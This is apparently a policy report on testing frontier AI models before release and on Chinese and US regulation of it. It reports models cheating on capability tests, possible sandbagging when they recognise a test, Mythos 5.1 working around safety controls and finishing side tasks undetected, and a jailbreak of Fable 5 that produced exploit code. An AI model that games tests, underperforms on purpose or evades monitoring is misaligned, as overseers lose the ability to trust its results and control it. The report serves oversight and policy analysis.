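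How to count cheating depends on what the test is for. An employer who wants software that does the assigned job should count it as failure. A regulator worried about what a model could do for someone with no scruples might reasonably count some of it as evidence of ability, although finding a bug in a test doesn't show that the model can finish a week's work. If a law set its threshold at 100 hours but had no rule for counting cheating, the same attempts could put the model above or below the threshold.

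METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement is sensible, but it would be least reliable if a model suddenly broke the trend. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information. METR says it changed no conclusions after the company's review, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

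Smaller choices can also change a result. Anthropic updated its virology test that includes images so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and it is probably right. But if the threshold had been 0.57, only Opus 5 would have exceeded it on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new one.

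### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. It may also deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging, and so hide a dangerous ability. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. This weakens the assumption that the model would act the same way outside the test, though it does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

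More attempts won't help if the model can tell that they are tests, because even 300 clean results would show only how it behaves in tests. Under OpenAI's rules, testers should either find a way to elicit what the model can do despite sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for its ability. To set that limit, they would have to know roughly how much the model was holding back.

OpenAI had noticed and shared GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour, which partly reassured METR. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since the developer could have fixed the problem but the model could also have learned to avoid detection. METR says ordinary tests before release can't establish which happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

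Records of a model's use inside the company provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging but did find rare cases of the model working around safety controls to finish a user's task. In separate tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had examined at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the absence of detected sandbagging slightly less reassuring.

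### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Test scores are only part of that evidence, and the developer has to explain why all of it together justifies a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of argument that safety cases for frontier AI typically use.

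An inability argument is the claim that the model can't do the dangerous thing. METR used this reasoning in its report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's 50 per cent time horizon at 75 to 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which METR had already found unlikely to automate AI research or to escape and copy itself.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model may be able to cause harm but claims that safeguards will prevent it. Anthropic makes this kind of argument about CB-1. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

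In November 2026 OpenAI said it had started using safety cases. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on alignment as the model gains wider access.

A safety case can combine evidence that no single score could capture. Suppose a model is good at hacking, but the developer offers it only through a monitored service and can withdraw it within minutes. A pass mark on a hacking test would not account for those protections, whereas in a safety case the developer would have to explain why they were enough. Reviewers can also use a safety case to see which claim lacks evidence.

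But the developer writes the argument and has an incentive to make it persuasive. Checking a safety case takes time, expertise and access to the company's records, while an outsider can easily see that 0.81 is higher than 0.80. An agency as small as CAISSI could check safety cases for only a few models at a time. Different protections may also share a weakness. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers, so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm, but a model that hid its intentions could defeat both the alignment tests and some of the monitoring.

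Developers also have to say how much risk is acceptable so that a reviewer can decide whether a model meets the limit, and most have been vague about it. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety rules of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate. The scores measure written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice.

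Experts also disagree on how to assess the risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus, and notes that most existing standards on AI risk were written for systems with narrower uses. Two competent reviewers could therefore read the same safety case and reach different conclusions.

Arguments by comparison can also carry an error from one model to the next if the first model is riskier than its developer thinks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, supported its risk assessment partly by comparing the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. By September the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

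### Which decisions the tests can support

Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A single genuine success proves the ability, at least under the test conditions. To rule the ability out, testers must have chosen the right tasks and tried hard enough, and the model must not have held back. The result must also hold if someone later gives the model better tools or more computing power.

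Current tests can justify restricting a model or strengthening its safeguards before release, even if the developer hasn't proved that the model is dangerous. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out Critical abilities, and this was a better use of the evidence than waiting for certainty.

Tests can reasonably support offering a model as a hosted service if the model is clearly less capable than those already in wide use. The developer can watch for problems, add users gradually and withdraw the model if the tests turn out to be wrong. For a model close to a dangerous threshold, the decision depends more on the safeguards, and a few hundred tests without a failure can't show that the safeguards almost never fail.

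Tests before release provide the weakest evidence for openly releasing the weights of a model near a dangerous threshold. The developer can't rely on safeguards or on withdrawing the model later, so it has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability and that nobody will be able to add it cheaply.

An approval law also has to specify what happens when tests are inconclusive. If officials must approve a model unless tests prove it dangerous, developers benefit from weak tests. If developers must prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, the most capable models may never qualify, however good their safeguards are. A more workable rule would assume a model has a dangerous ability when tests can't rule it out, and base approval on the evidence that its safeguards work.

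## Laws and bills that require filing or review before release

China requires companies to send test results to the government before they open a chatbot to the public, and its system is the largest of this kind. The United States has no federal equivalent, but four proposals were circulating in Congress in 2026. They differ on who should examine a model and what should happen when officials miss a deadline.

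### Filing in China

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the measures govern these services directly, while supporting documents give the practical detail.

A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must assess the service and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which passes the file to the national office.

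In practice, a company waits for the regulator to accept its filing before it opens the service to everyone, so filing works much more like a licence than a duty to notify. The wait can last months, and the rules give the company no right to launch if officials are slow or do nothing.

A company that uses a model only for its own work does not have to file, and neither does a university that studies one or a developer that sells only abroad. Because the requirement depends on who the model is offered to, a modest public chatbot needs a filing even though a far more capable model used only inside a laboratory does not.

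Many companies build products on another firm's foundation model. They must choose a model that has already been filed, and can then use a lighter procedure called registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, including 238 added that year, and the total has grown since.

### What the Chinese tests measure

Two documents set out the tests. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

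The tests begin with the training data. Before a company collects text from a website or dataset, it must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must sample again after collection and apply the same limit. Even if a source passes, the company must filter the data before training.

The company then tests the model's answers. At least 90 per cent of a sample must be free of 31 listed risks. The rule applies to the answers before any filtering, so users should see fewer bad answers than the testers do.

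A chatbot could pass such a test by refusing almost every question, so the standard also limits refusals. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a site that explains compliance rules, the company keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 it should refuse and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer.

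With samples of this size, luck matters near the pass mark. A model that would refuse exactly 95 per cent of all the questions it should refuse would still fail on a random sample of 300 more than four times in ten. At a true rate of 93 per cent, it would pass about one time in ten. A sensible company therefore aims for at least 97 per cent, a rate at which its model would pass about 98 per cent of the time.

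Much of the Chinese standard is a performance standard because it sets these numbers. Other parts prescribe procedures. For example, the person who labels a piece of training data may not also review it.

The 31 risks in TC260-003 mostly concern content, such as subversion, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of other people's rights. Two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers. The document's American translators note that some of these risks, such as leaks of personal information, are common worries around the world, while the guidance on questions about China's political system and history is specific to the country's censored internet.

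A 90 per cent pass mark is reasonable for content of this kind, because one offensive answer rarely does much damage, but it would be useless for instructions on making a pathogen, since an attacker could ask ten times. TC260 tells companies to pay attention to AI that may deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI for malware and biological or chemical weapons. But its assessment chapter covers only training data, generated content and refusals, so a company can pass without measuring any of those abilities.

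Some Chinese experts would go further. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report written mainly in Beijing, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set thresholds in advance and remain able to shut the system down. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report, but it does not represent the views of those companies or the Chinese government.

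China could add such tests to its filing system fairly easily, because companies already have to wait for officials before launch. The tests would still miss a dangerous model that its developer used only internally.

### Filing first, standard later

Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect. The standards committee published a first draft of its detailed requirements that October and the final version in February 2024. The national standard took effect more than two years after filing began.

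The first applicants therefore had a legal duty to show that their services were safe, but no published pass rate to aim for. That gave officials wide discretion, and it meant the people who wrote the standard could learn from real filings. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But it supports the filing process, and a company that ignored it would struggle to persuade the regulator another way. In a note on the Standardization Administration of China's text, its translators doubt how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often. The standard's first full year in force was 2026, so there has been little time to see how enforceable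 those parts are.

### Four American proposals

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the oldest of the four American proposals, in 2025. According to Biometric Update, a developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing or for deploying a model without complying. The ban on deploying without complying extends to open-source release.

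Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill grew out of the much longer Great American AI Act. Congress was reacting to the Hugging Face breach that week. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a separate kill switch bill on the same day.

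Anthropic's draft became public in October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports the main provisions. The American AI Security Act, the fourth proposal, is the only one built around a fixed-deadline review of each model.

| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act |
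|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same compute threshold, with extra duties for developers that exceed revenue and spending limits | Very large training runs, plus AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Powerful models, which the Commerce Department would define |
| Evidence | Technical materials and government tests | A public report at release; outside assessments for the largest developers | Developers' tests, public reports and periodic outside evaluations | Access to the model, training details, safety tests and release plans |
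| Decision-maker | Energy Department runs the tests | Developer decides on release; Commerce Secretary can halt | Developer decides on release; a federal judge can halt | National Security Agency (NSA) reviews and recommends changes |
| Clock | No known limit for each model | None before release; 45 days for a provisional halt and 90 for a final one | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | 30 days, plus one possible extension of 30 |
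| If time runs out | No known rule | The halt ends | No known effect on release | The developer may release |
| Appeal | No known special route | A hearing in the department, then a federal court in Washington | A judge decides from the start | No known special route |

The thresholds for Anthropic's draft come from a framework the company published in June, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The final wording could differ.

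None of the four had become law by December 2026. The House had referred the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act to two committees each, and the law firm Baker Botts still called Anthropic's text an early, private draft in November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. On 17 November Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, was already talking about priorities for the next Congress.

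### When the reviewer misses the deadline

The American AI Security Act would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the agency took too long, the developer could release the model anyway.

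Suppose five developers submit models on the same day, and the NSA has enough staff to review two at a time, spending 30 days on each. It would finish two on day 30, two more on day 60, and the fifth on day 90. But the fifth developer could release its model after day 60, a month before the review was finished. The agency's budget therefore matters as much as its powers, because without enough staff it could not complete every review before developers were free to release their models.

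The opposite rule would ban release until the agency had answered. An understaffed agency would then hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, which is what opponents of approval fear most. A compromise would be to send late cases to a senior official, who would have to decide within a few days and give reasons. The developer would get an answer, and no unreviewed model would be released just because the agency missed its deadline.

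Commerce would also have to specify in its regulations when the clock starts. Starting it when a developer first submits a model would let the developer file little documentation and wait, but starting it only when the file is complete would let officials delay the start by repeatedly asking for more documents.

A firm deadline also gives the bill some legal protection. Mark and Scher found that American courts have tolerated licensing schemes for speech when decisions are made promptly, and a review with no time limit would be harder to defend.

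As Biometric Update describes it, the Risk Evaluation Act bans deployment by developers who don't comply with its testing programme, but sets no mark that a model must reach. A company that cooperated fully could apparently release a model that did badly. The lack of a required mark may matter less here, because the Energy Department would know the results even if the company's customers and competitors didn't.

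The department would then have to use those results to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days of enactment, including standards, certification and licensing. The sponsors therefore put compulsory tests first, standards second and approval last. They also want the department to consider extreme measures, including nationalisation, if tests suggest that superintelligence is likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

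In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer responds to the objection that review would stifle innovation by saying the country can deploy AI safely and still "win the race the right way". A wait of at most 60 days is short compared with drug approval, but every substantial modification could start another wait.

### A power to halt in place of a veto

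The FRONTIER Act lets the developer decide whether to release a model. Before or when deploying it, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Nobody has to approve the report.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers themselves would weigh a model's benefits against its risks, although they have a strong incentive to release it.

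The bill's wording supports that objection. The bill aims for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring its customers $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cause a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. The earlier evidence on testing gives little reason to think anyone can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance.

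The bill would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power covers development and internal use as well as public release, so the Secretary could stop a model before launch if the government knew about the danger. Large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. China's filing rules have nothing comparable for models that stay inside a company.

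The bar for using the power is high. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that helped criminals commit thousands of small frauds worth $5 billion in total would probably not qualify, because no single fraud would be large enough.

### An agency or a judge

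The FRONTIER Act sets out the emergency procedure. Suppose the Secretary decides that the danger is too close to allow any warning and serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer must comply on the order's timetable or face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. It has until 11 March to request a hearing within the department, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer applies on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide.

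The provisional order ends by 15 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Delay by officials benefits the developer in this procedure too.

A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until there is a final one, unless it claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. It could lose six weeks of sales before then. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court could consider non-constitutional objections to it. A federal court in Washington could review a final order, but could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the review unless the court suspended it.

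Anthropic's draft would reverse this sequence. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The judge could act only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act and that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

The choice between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depends on who should bear the burden while the facts are unclear. Under the Act, the company loses sales while it argues that the model is safe, whereas the draft may leave the public exposed while the government prepares its case. That delay need not be long, because American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but the government would still have to persuade someone outside the executive branch.

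The June export order kept Anthropic's most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks. The company therefore has an interest in making the next order harder to issue, though customers who relied on the models might want the same protection. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent improvised orders. Its emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could challenge any other such order in court. The clause may be easy to avoid, because it applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the reason for an order. An official could cite trade policy or espionage instead.

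### Government testers or licensed auditors

Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review. When the June executive order came out, he said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His point about clearances is strong for cyberattacks and weapons, because some of the most useful tests are classified and a private auditor can't check a model's answers against classified information it hasn't seen.

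The FRONTIER Act would require only "very large" developers to hire an independent verification organisation. These are companies that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the past three years.

1. A private body applies to Commerce for a licence. It sets out the tests and methods it would use, and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer chooses a licensed body and gives it access to staff, records and systems.
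3. At least every six months, the body reports to the developer and the government at the same time on whether the developer's safety practices are adequate.
4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the body then has seven days to say whether those plans are good enough.
5. If the body finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

These reports are scheduled by date, not by release. A developer could receive a good report in January, release a new model in March and not face its next full assessment until July. The bill reduces this gap by requiring the auditor to report within seven days if it decides that new abilities have made its earlier findings wrong, and by letting Commerce order an extra assessment at any time. But the developer does not have to wait for either before releasing the March model.

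Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers this arrangement the bill's greatest strength. He argues that technical standards written into a statute would soon be out of date, whereas licensed experts can keep changing their tests. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and private regulators compete to achieve them.

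King expects developers to avoid auditors who are slow or incompetent. They might avoid strict ones for the same reasons. Developers pay the auditors that judge them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a quarter of its income.

The main protection against lenient auditing is the auditor's licence. Commerce must revoke it if models that the auditor verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing proof. This limit on liability may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since a single disaster could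 otherwise bankrupt an auditor that had made an honest mistake.

The government would still need its own experts. Commerce must find every part of an applicant's plan adequate before it grants a licence, and it can't judge that well unless it understands the tests. Two auditors could also win licences with different methods, and a developer could then choose the auditor more likely to suit it. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that the centre can supply shared methods. The Great American AI Act would have given the centre $100 million a year and a role in the system, but the FRONTIER Act gives it neither.

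Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. As reported, registration seems less demanding than a licence that requires officials to approve the auditor's methods, though the draft's full requirements for evaluators are not public.

King also wants to close two gaps in the FRONTIER Act's thresholds. The strictest tier covers only companies that meet both a spending and a revenue threshold, so a research company with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion and still escape it. King would make meeting either threshold sufficient, as Anthropic's framework already does. The bill also lets Commerce raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even if better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

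### What states require at release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has, since 1 January 2026, required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. No official has to read the report before deployment. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An annual audit does not delay a release either, although a bad result could make the next launch much harder to defend.

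Federal proposals borrow from these laws and would also displace parts of them. The FRONTIER Act's release report closely resembles California's, and Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft also uses language from California. Both proposals would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says he and Trahan want a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

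King reports that more than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the Great American AI Act's override of state laws. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's override covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

The override would also begin before the federal checks that are supposed to replace state law. ARI expects the market for private auditors to take years to develop, and the bill's timetable also allows for a delay. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not have to hire an auditor until at least a year after the first suitable one received a licence. Even if Commerce granted a licence on the day it finished the rules, that duty might not start until about 18 months after enactment.

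Compliance audits for large developers could start sooner, within a year. The bill blocks states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and lawyers could dispute whether that covers laws already in force. If it does, Illinois could lose its power to require audits, and no federal audit would have to take place for up to a year afterward.

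## Government review without published standards

While Congress debated these bills, the executive branch was already influencing when models reached the public. In June 2026 it issued an order that led Anthropic to shut down two models, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a third. It did both without publishing the standards a model had to meet before release.

### Testing by agreement

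Government testing of AI models began as cooperation with developers. On 5 May the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their agreements, so every major American developer now took part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements gave officials evidence about the models, but CAISI did not announce any test result that a model had to achieve before release.

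The White House was already going further by opposing wider access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Anthropic had shared the model with 50 organisations so that they could repair their software, and wanted to add another 70. The White House cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both those organisations and the government.

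Officials were also planning an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in early May some wanted first access to new models without the power to block their release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says that one draft reportedly allowed 90 days for review, but the signing was delayed and the final order allowed 30.

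### The text of the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the text on the White House website contains four provisions on frontier models.

1. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the classified threshold of cyber ability that makes a model a covered frontier model.
2. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
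3. Developers and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
4. Nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose the government receives a model on 1 September and the partners receive it on 1 October. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so public release could come much later than 1 October.

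The order contains no pass mark and no rule for what happens if officials dislike what they find. A purely voluntary scheme can work without either, because the developer can release the model anyway. But both matter if the government can stop a release by other means.

The order leaves those other means in place. Its ban on licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers that federal departments have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue on the basis of its assurance that review was voluntary.

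### From launch to shutdown

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shuts both down for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group |
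| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 8 July | The administration reportedly clears a broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for Americans as well.

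The legal basis was export control, which normally requires companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department's letter ending the restrictions, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, lifted the licence requirement for "deemed" exports as well as ordinary ones. A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national there, so the controls also affected users inside the country. Anthropic's statement refers to "national security authorities" but does not name the regulation. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the security policy think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

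### What remains in dispute

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The administration explained publicly that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If that is right, shutting down Fable took little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but government testers could check it by repeating the tests. Officials may also have worried about what else the technique would unlock, since Fable's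 underlying model was Mythos, which Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than almost any human expert.

CNAS reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, because a company with only verbal evidence might reasonably hesitate to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

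Observers also disagree about the motive for the June directive, and no public evidence settles the question. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by size, said he could not tell whether the directive targeted Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had provoked the directive by describing its product as a munition.

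According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. The company had therefore cooperated with testing, but it still lost its model three days after release.

### The terms of return

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. He said publicly that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Either account would be hard to turn into a test that another developer could run.

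Anthropic was more specific. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier stops the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised selected agencies expanded early access to its models and safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and its reports on attackers before publication. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued work already under way.

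A developer preparing its next launch could not tell which of these concessions had mattered. The government may have required a 99 per cent success rate, or 95 per cent might have been enough. The promise of computing power may have influenced the decision more than the classifier did, or not at all.

### GPT-5.6

Before the limited preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and it told officials which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned to open access to everyone. The public had to wait 13 days for access.

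This disruption was much smaller than Anthropic's because no customer lost a product already in use and the partners could start work at once. But outsiders could learn even less from it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made either company's models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, suggested that even the administration did not know which safety practices would satisfy it.

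### A framework for invited companies

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which could have answered these questions. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. A White House official acknowledged the difference but said that unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

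Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on a White House meeting with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the 30-day review, secure facilities would hold the model, only certain employees could use it, and a detailed log would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, so no single office would be in charge. The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Submitting late makes the test results more relevant to the final product but leaves less time to fix a problem before launch.

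The reported exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. The order's text does not distinguish between open and closed models. Nobody can recall published weights, yet the framework would exempt them and review hosted models, which a company can withdraw within hours, as Anthropic did. Officials may have had other reasons, such as helping American open models compete with Chinese ones, but they have not published any.

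Smaller developers had particular reason to object because many seemed likely to fall outside the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the advocacy group ARI argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. American allies did not know whether their governments could count as trusted partners. Conner noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

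### A small and silent testing centre

The government might have partly offset this secrecy by publishing its test results. If CAISI had reported how each model performed and how the government responded, developers could have compared their models with earlier ones, much as lawyers use past cases. But in June, the week Fable came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

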